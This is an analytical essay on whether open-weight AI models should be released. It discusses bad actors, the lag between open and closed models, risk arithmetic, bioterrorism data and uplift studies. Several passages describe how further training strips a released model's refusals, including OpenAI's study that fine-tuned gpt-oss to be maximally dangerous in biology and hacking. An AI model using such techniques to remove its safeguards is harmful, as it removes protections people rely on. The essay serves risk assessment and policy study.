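# Open-weight AI, bad actors, and whether those who seek power are fit to hold it

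## The dispute and what open release means

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download, run and alter. Because this includes people who mean harm, critics of open release conclude that developers should keep their most powerful models to themselves and decide who may use them. Defenders of open release reply that someone must then make those decisions, and that the people who end up with that kind of power are often the least fit to hold it. The dispute dates back to the founding of OpenAI, the company that now makes ChatGPT.

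In December 2015 the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the co-chairs of OpenAI, a new research laboratory with more than a billion dollars in pledges, for *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015). Musk said he wanted AI to be widespread, with many AIs rather than a few. Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether OpenAI wouldn't be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the comic film villain.

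Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* quotes Altman's answer in full. Altman argued that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that the same should hold once everyone has AI, because "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought the real danger was a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract Dr. Evil if he got hold of it.

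Altman did not deny that Dr. Evil would get the technology. He assumed that good people would outnumber bad ones, and that the many could stop a few who might strike first. The second assumption is separate from the first and harder to defend. He also assumed that a single holder would be worse than many. Two years later, OpenAI's founders were arguing by email over which of them might end up in control. The promise did not last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its table of models as available only through the company's service, though OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025.

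Alexander thought we should worry about careless actors, who cause harm without intending it, rather than Dr. Evil. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work along the way, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on untested, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everybody. The danger in this case is a machine that nobody controls, whereas bad actors, who intend serious harm, need a model that does what they want. Alexander did allow that if an AI could become more powerful than an army very quickly and still obey its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real problem and giving him the research would be a mistake.

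### What a developer gives up on release

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The fixed numbers are called *weights*. Training sets them through many small corrections over vast amounts of text, which takes enormous computing power. Software for running the calculation is easy to get, so anyone who has the file of weights effectively has the model.

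The developer of a *closed model* keeps that file on its own computers and sells the use of it. Customers send in text and get text back. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file. People often call such models "open-source", but the standard definition of open source also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. This hardly matters for the question of bad actors, since nobody needs the training data to run the model.

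Anyone may download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's newest model as "3T-class", which means about three trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up about three terabytes. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes a rack of specialised processors, owned or rented. Hardware becomes less of an obstacle with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that, as of August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching frontier models (the best of their day) within a year or less.

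Anyone who has the weights can also change them. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on a much smaller and carefully chosen set of examples, that changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and to teach the assistant to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is the earlier Kimi K3 with a large amount of extra training, which raised its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs from 55.95% to 61.2%.

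Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Moonshot deleted the page, every copy already downloaded would still work. By contrast, a company that finds something alarming in a closed model can correct it for all its customers at once, or switch it off.

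The developer also cannot see how an open-weight model is used on someone else's hardware. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's computers, where staff and software can look for signs of misuse and suspend accounts. Moonshot can monitor customers who use Kimi through its own paid service, but people who want to hide what they are doing can run the model elsewhere.

The developer also cannot keep its safeguards in place after releasing the weights. Its filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can weaken them. That leaves the licence to limit how people use the model. Epoch AI sorts open releases by their licence terms, with categories including "unrestricted", "restricted use" and "non-commercial", but restrictions in a licence only deter people who care about complying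 with them.

A company that withholds a model can still publish it later, but it cannot withdraw a model that users already have. This favours waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, though waiting has drawbacks too. The permanence that alarms critics is also what many users want, because no supplier can take the model away from them. Mozilla opens its report with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

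### The argument in five steps

A *power-seeker* here is a person who wants power over others and works to get it, for whatever purpose. The usual case against restriction runs as follows.

1. Wide access to a powerful model lets bad actors pursue harmful goals.
2. Restricting access would prevent this only if someone could pick out the good actors.
3. No one reliably can.
4. Those who end up with restricted access will be disproportionately power-seekers, who are unfit to hold it.
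5. So restriction is no safer than release.

This argument is slightly odd for a defender of openness to make, because it starts by conceding the critics' main point. Many defenders would rather not concede it. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reported that when Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's international business, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. The reply is fair, but it concerns flaws that leave a model's users exposed, and premise 1 is about users who are themselves the danger. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous, and argues that the greater risk is what government restrictions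 would do to innovation and liberty. That doesn't refute premise 1 either, since open models can be worth having and still be useful to criminals.

The better objections to premise 1 are about how much bad actors gain. A bad actor who could do the same damage with a search engine, or with last year's open model, gains little from this year's. And if defenders gain more than attackers from the same release, the premise is true but does little to settle the dispute. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies made the point about defenders in an open letter of July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed it.

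Critics of release should object to premise 2. A bank that turns away most fraudsters does something useful even if it cannot vouch for the honesty of any customer. Similarly, a gatekeeper for AI might help a good deal by excluding some bad actors and catching others in the act, without identifying the good ones. If so, restriction can help even if premise 3 is true. How much it helps is an empirical question that depends on how many bad actors still get access and how much harm each can do.

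Premise 4 has a different weakness because it changes the meaning of "access". In premises 2 and 3, the people with access are customers. Closed models have a great many of them, nearly all of whom want help with ordinary tasks, and nobody thinks they are disproportionately hungry for power. Premise 4 is plausible, if at all, only about the few company heads, major investors and officials who control the weights. But those people hold the weights of their own models whether or not they publish them. Premise 4 therefore favours release only if release weakens their hold by giving others something comparable, and a defender of openness needs to show that it does.

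Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Release and restriction each carry a risk, and "no safer" is a claim about which risk is larger, but the premises don't establish the size of either. Someone could accept all four and still think that a hundred reckless strangers with a dangerous tool are worse than one ambitious executive, or the reverse.

The conclusion also presents the choice as all or nothing, but few of the people involved see it that way. Amodei's company has the most to gain from a ban, and its critics accuse it of wanting one, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that he calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, tighter controls on advanced chips, and a crackdown on developers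 who train their models on the outputs of better ones. He also argued that a ban on Chinese open models would mostly miss the bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The disagreement is therefore about the most capable models.

### How close open models are to the frontier

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the closed models would keep their abilities out of most hands only for months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly ahead of it. Epoch counted a model as not clearly ahead if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled data.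 If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

By the end of October, Epoch had published newer figures only for particular kinds of task: a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, and about seven on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. More recently, Mozilla fitted a trend to data on how long a task models can complete and got about 4.4 months. The latest figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the increase is the 29 days since then, because the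 lag grows daily until the next open release reduces it. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December and the strongest American open model on the same index, was 177 days behind.

Other models are further behind, some by a long way. They include GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Mistral Large 4 from France, and two new American models, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without the two American models, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. An American rule on open release would therefore not reach most of the strongest open models.

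The true gap is probably wider than the headline figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best work. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that the figures understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but allows that the outside companies hosting open models for private tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

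The scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how much the choice of test matters. The last column covers software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (coding), % | Terminal-Bench Science, % | Amazon's held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
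| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

The open models beat the closed ones on the first test, but on the science test the better open model scores little more than half as much as either closed model. Amazon chose the tasks in the last column and had a product to sell, yet its own model still trails the closed ones there by 15 points or more. A bad actor with a particular project would care about the gap on that kind of work, which an average over many benchmarks may not reflect well.

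A fair reading of this evidence is that open models trail closed ones by three to eight months at the end of 2026, counting from the day a closed model goes on sale, not the day its developer first got it working. This bears on premise 2 because, as long as some capable developer keeps publishing weights, a company that keeps its own model closed only delays bad actors from getting those abilities. If a closed model that could do something really dangerous went on sale in January, an open model with the same ability might follow between April and September.

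## How many bad actors it takes

Once a dangerous model is free to download, the harm depends on how many bad actors have it and how many it takes to do serious damage. Altman's answer to Levy was that most people are good, so together they can contain the rest. That works for burglary, because each burglar takes a limited amount and the honest majority can afford locks, police and insurance. It doesn't work if one person can do damage that nobody can stop or repair, even if 99.9999% of people are good.

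### Two stories about home-made bombs

Alexander opened his Slate Star Codex essay with an alternative history. In 1914 H. G. Wells had imagined an atomic bomb that a man could carry in a handbag. In Alexander's version, some rich and well-meaning people take this seriously in 1920 and worry that the first country to get the bomb will rule the world. They learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is rare enough for one country to corner. So they have their physicists design a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. But if it is put together slightly wrong, it explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. They send instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly, and within a week faulty bombs have destroyed both hemispheres.

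Alexander's story doesn't require anyone to be wicked. He was criticizing OpenAI's founders, who he thought were so afraid of a monopoly that they had chosen something worse. He pointed out that America was the only nuclear power for a while, and that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki it mostly failed to press its advantage. But the story is persuasive because the bomb he invented is easy to build, has almost unlimited power and leaves no time for a defence. If a badly built bomb destroyed only the workshop where it was made, people would learn to stop building them after losing a lot of workshops.

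In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics. But some of the students barred from the subject would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Once the secret was out, nihilists and extortionists would have destroyed many cities, with help from people who just wanted to see what would happen.

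Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that these people and others whom no punishment would deter make up more than one person in a million. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Each of Bostrom's bombs destroys one city, so bringing down civilisation takes hundreds of bombers, whereas in Alexander's story one clumsy mechanic is enough. Bostrom therefore considers both how easy an attack is and how much it destroys. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, he thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. He also assumes there is no effective defence. He accepts that a dangerous period ends when protection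 becomes affordable, but protection against nuclear weapons may never become affordable.

Neither story is evidence that such a technology exists. Bostrom says the question is open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no such technology remains to be discovered. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that many people believe small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, germs or computers, but that he had not yet seen a data series showing it. He also worried about designing policy around very unlikely extremes. The lack of data is a good objection to the claim that the world is already drifting towards easy nukes. It is a weaker objection to the claim that one invention might take us there in a single step, since we couldn't predict such a jump from a trend line.

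### One in a million, many times over

The arithmetic behind both stories is short. Suppose that N people hold a technology, that each has the same chance p of using it for mass harm, and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that a given holder does no harm is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Let p, the chance that any one holder attacks, be one in a million. With a thousand holders, the chance of at least one attack is about 0.1%. With a million it is about 63%, and with ten million it is above 99.99%. The chance rises with the number of holders even though people are no worse.

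Making people better helps less than one might hope. Halving p lowers the chance from 63% to 39% with a million holders, but only to 99.3% with ten million. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk of devastation from an easy weapon by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers needed is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old number of attackers and the new one, and a factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, the chance of that is 5% to 10%.

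A gatekeeper who kept such a weapon from half of the people who would misuse it would face the same problem. This limits the comparison with a bank in the previous section. A bank that turns away half its fraudsters cuts its losses roughly in half, because each fraudster can steal only a limited amount.

The formula is accurate only if holders act independently, and in several ways they don't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the technology turns out to be useless for mass harm, and a 10% chance that each holder's p is ten in a million. On average p is still one in a million, but with a million holders the chance of at least one attack is now about 10%, not 63%. The expected number of attacks is still one, because there would be about ten attacks if the technology did prove useful for mass harm. The 63% figure applies only if there is no shared obstacle that would stop everyone at once.

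Attacks also cluster through imitation, since Bostrom expects more people to use an easy weapon once one attack has made the idea famous. The people who hold a new technology are not a random sample either. Most people who download a language model are presumably programmers and hobbyists, but someone who wants one for an attack will get one. Under open release, N is therefore closer to the number of people who could use the model than to the number who have downloaded it. A closed model with a thousand insiders has a much smaller N, although each insider may be able to do much more, as a later section discusses.

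### People who mean no harm

The same formula covers mistakes if p is the chance of a catastrophic blunder. Alexander originally worried about a blunder of this kind, in which Dr. Amoral downloads Dr. Good's unfinished work and switches it on. By 2026 he was less worried. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained that he and other early critics of OpenAI had expected AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, which would have let anybody with an open model run a leading laboratory. Progress turned out to need enormous computing power, and most people who download a model can use it but cannot turn it into a better one.

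This change in the facts helps more with Dr. Amoral than with Dr. Evil. Dr. Amoral wanted to finish the machine and now needs a data centre to do so, but Dr. Evil only wanted to use it.

Carelessness also matters in the decision to publish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the step happens more often than it should. The people who act are the ones who most overestimate its benefits or underestimate its dangers, and the others can't stop them. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) illustrates this with five people who can each release a dangerous technology. Four decide against it, but the fifth releases it anyway. Adding people to the group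 makes a release more likely.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish one like it has a 10% chance of misjudging this. With five such developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With twenty, it is 88%. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance will rise more slowly. Still, companies in China, America and France already publish strong models, and caution at most of them doesn't prevent the least cautious from releasing one.

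Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer to the group to some extent. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a serious objection, pointing out that Bostrom and his co-authors themselves concede that the historical record doesn't support the principle. The group can also be wrong, and a scientist or whistleblower who waited for its permission might never have received it. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* adds that people may already conform more than their private judgement warrants, in which case asking them to defer further would go too far.

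A developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a release. This is a better reason for deference here than anything in the general theory, but it applies only to models that really might do irreversible harm.

### A few strong attackers or many weak ones

The discussion so far assumes that every holder is equally likely to cause a disaster. In practice a government laboratory can do things that a lone amateur can't, but there are far more amateurs. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model of biological attacks to find out which group poses the greater risk. In the model, an attacker must complete several steps between forming the intention and causing an outbreak. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

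In a simplified version of the model, a million weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing each step, a hundred strong actors each have a 0.9 chance, and everyone tries. To get the expected number of actors in each group who pass every step, the chance of passing one step is raised to the power of the number of steps, then multiplied by the size of the group.

| Steps | Successes among 1,000,000 weak actors | Successes among 100 strong actors |
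|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |

A successful attacker is probably a strong actor if the attack takes five steps, but probably a weak one if it takes four. Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' successes by ten but raises the strong actors' by only about a ninth. If the same small fraction of each group tries, both groups' successes fall in proportion and the comparison doesn't change. If the weak actors are ten times less likely to try, they don't account for most of the successes until the attack is down to three steps.

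The full model gives the same pattern. According to *Who Should We Fear More*, the likely culprit is a powerful actor even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. When the steps are unequal, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023) stresses this because one step much harder than the rest could overturn a conclusion about who is most dangerous. Suppose only one in 100,000 weak actors can complete the hardest of four steps. Even if AI made them certain to complete the other three, only ten of the million weak actors would succeed, fewer than the number of strong actors who would.

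My two groups also leave out the people in between. Suppose that 1% of the million are more talented than they look and pass each step with a chance of 0.5, while the other 99% are slightly worse, so that the average at the first step is still 0.1. About 320 people then pass all five steps, compared with ten in the table, and nearly all of the 320 come from the talented 1%. An average success rate can therefore make a large group look much safer than it is.

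For AI, then, the question is which steps, if any, a model removes. It might explain a technique to someone who would otherwise have needed years of training, but it can't provide money, a laboratory or manual skill. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers' safety tests often leave the imagined attacker vague, and proposes describing each one by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without that description, a finding that a model is "helpful" doesn't show whether the model removed the step that was stopping an attacker. The next section looks at what such tests have measured.

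### What attackers have managed so far

Few people have tried to kill on a large scale with germs, and most of those who tried had little success. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, collects the figures. One survey of the twentieth century found 14 cases in which terrorists were interested in biological weapons, and in eight of those they obtained one. A database lists 581 attempts by non-state groups and individuals to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. For individuals seeking biological weapons, the figure was 10 out of 48. These rates are probably too high, because failed attempts are less likely to be noticed.

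People who get a weapon can also fail to kill anyone with it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but its attempts to spray botulinum failed. Ordinary terrorist attacks often kill no one either, with only about 25% in Europe and 11% in the United States causing any deaths.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Alexander found it reassuring that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one, and that the list leaves out people whom the police caught before they released anything. This is good evidence that the typical bioterrorist is incompetent. It is weaker evidence about the danger, because Bostrom's argument is about the worst case, which a median doesn't measure.

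Attackers may have failed because they lacked skill, which AI might supply. *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, the record of attacks understates how many people have the motive, because people rarely attempt what they know they can't do. *The main goal of my work* adds that the kind of attacker may also change. Terrorists have usually had political goals that killing everybody wouldn't achieve. A person who thinks the planet would be better off without humans doesn't have that reason to hold back, but until now has had very little chance of success.

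This is hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks that people would have made with more skill. The limited evidence is mixed. Righetti cites a study in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, so the police are not reliably stopping them early, although it is unclear how much the attackers did in that time. But many lone attackers tell somebody about their plans, and a model that teaches laboratory technique won't necessarily change that.

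Righetti estimates how often "lone wolves" would try to build a virus and start an epidemic. The term means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Among people able to make such a virus, Righetti guesses that about 0.3 per million of those with doctorates in laboratory biology would try in a given year. The guess is 0.03 per million for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 per million for others. These rates are well below one in a million, but they are yearly and would add up over time.

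Multiplying these estimates gives about a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year without further help from AI. Righetti then supposes that an AI system enables another 10% of the science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The chance rises to about 1% a year, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% without this help to 0.6% with it.

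These are judgements about something that has never happened, so the way the figures change is more informative than their exact values, which deserve little trust. On Righetti's central estimates, biologists with doctorates account for roughly 70% of the expected attempts by capable people before the AI help, but only about a fifth afterwards, when most come from people with a bachelor's degree. This is the same crossover as in the table above, but with numbers from people who study the subject. Righetti also assumes that the less expert would try at twice the rate, in addition to more of them being able to succeed, so part of the extra risk comes from an assumption about motive.

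Alexander accepts that AI could make bioterrorism much worse, but he expects a warning first. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban open-weight models. He admits that the warning may not come in time, because attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. If terrorists took up biological weapons at the twentieth-century survey's rate of 14 cases in a hundred years, the chance of no case in a two-year period would be about three in four. The database lists more attempts, and at its rate a warning would be more likely.

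Alexander answers that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. He is probably right about hacking. Criminals who break into computers are common and competent, and they do limited damage each time, so society can see the harm growing and respond. But a ban that follows a wave of hacking would only stop new releases, so the warning would come too late if people had already downloaded a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

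## What an open model adds to what bad actors can already do

How dangerous it is to give bad actors a model depends on how much they can do without it. *Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a task. *Marginal risk* is the risk an open release adds beyond the risk from existing tools, including search engines, closed models and earlier open models.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 4% with the best open model already out, and 5% with a new one. The new model adds three percentage points over the search engine, but only one over the model attackers can already use. A test that uses a search engine as its baseline would therefore make the risk added by the release look three times as large as it is.

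### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The idea of marginal risk entered the debate mainly through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which adapts a method from computer security. The paper sets out six steps that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should work through, and applies them to two kinds of misuse. The table gives its answers, as of early 2024.

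| Step | Finding flaws in software | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know, or of public figures |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping came first, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
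| 3. List the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Users can adapt a model to one victim and share it with non-experts, and several real cases exist |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the addition | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
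| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access and keep investing | Models already released will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The risks differ even though in both cases the developer can't recall the model or see how people use it. So how much open models help bad actors depends on the kind of harm, and evidence about one kind may be of very little use in judging another.

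Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found that six were incomplete. One of these had shown that open models could give accurate information about germs that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show on its own that open release makes things worse.

The framework has limits, which they admit. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also puts most of the work on whoever claims there is a danger. That is reasonable for a harm people could notice and correct, but less so for one they couldn't.

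### A baseline that rises with every release

A more serious problem with comparing each model to existing tools is that small increases compound. Suppose each new open model multiplies attackers' chance of success by 1.1. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start, and after twenty it is 6.7 times.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), written by OpenAI researchers about the company's August 2025 open-weight release, gpt-oss, warns that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any obvious jump. It advises developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) agrees, and recommends that developers review the cumulative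 trend from time to time. Some of its contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so they are conceding this despite having an interest in releasing.

Marginal risk is still a sensible measure for a developer deciding whether to publish one model. If a rival is about to publish something just as good, holding back does little more than delay access by a few months. Marginal risk is a poor measure for a government that could set rules for all developers, because its choice affects all their releases. If ten developers each publish because the other nine are going to, each can be right about its own marginal risk, yet together they can create a total risk that none of them would have chosen.

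### Biology: novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct evidence on biology, a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

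The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show whether the models helped. There were only nine, so luck could easily have decided which group came out ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that, with rates as low as the ones they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

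The partial results look better for the models. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

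They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect. A gain of that size on each of three tasks would nearly triple the chance of finishing all three. But their estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.3, so the trial gives no sign that the gains multiply this way.

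The participants' records contain clues to why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading instructions.

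Less reassuringly, more than half of the people who had the internet but no AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. If that holds for other tasks, then even before anyone released a model, part of the barrier that protects us from amateurs was lower than people thought.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker isn't limited to eight weeks of half-days and may know more biology to begin with. The trial also tested closed models, so it measures uplift and not the marginal risk of an open release. Those models are now old enough that, if open models trail closed ones by three to eight months, today's best open models should be more capable than any the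 participants used.

Models do much better on written tests than the trial would suggest. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that they now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out what went wrong in an experiment. This is consistent with the trial, because a trained biologist can spot a bad suggestion and use a good one. A model that does little for novices might therefore do more for the small group of skilled people who already account for much of the risk. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Nobody has run a trial like Hong's on such skilled people, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing so.

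### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Wallace and colleagues considered a much stronger attacker, one with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Before OpenAI published that model, they trained copies of it further to make them as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. This is a better test than counting how often the released model refuses, since attackers can retrain it too. The altered model refused almost nothing and was no less capable.

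In biology, the altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, where it was a point ahead. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It generally did slightly better than three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model and about the same as o3. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology, and went ahead.

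The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training. The comparison with o3 may understate it, because they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent an attacker who gets round the public version's safeguards. If those safeguards stop some attackers, gpt-oss offered those people help that the public version of o3 would have refused. The estimate of marginal risk therefore depends partly on how well closed models' safeguards work, which a later section covers.

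OpenAI was also judging its own product. Its researchers admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined team might have got more out of the model. They disclosed enough for outsiders to see these weaknesses, which a refusal rate would not have shown. But the finding is about a model from August 2025, and stronger open models have come out since. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models could reach the level OpenAI calls "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

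### Hacking

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can do all of it on a computer. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 throughout, and no model made progress in the simulated networks without hints.

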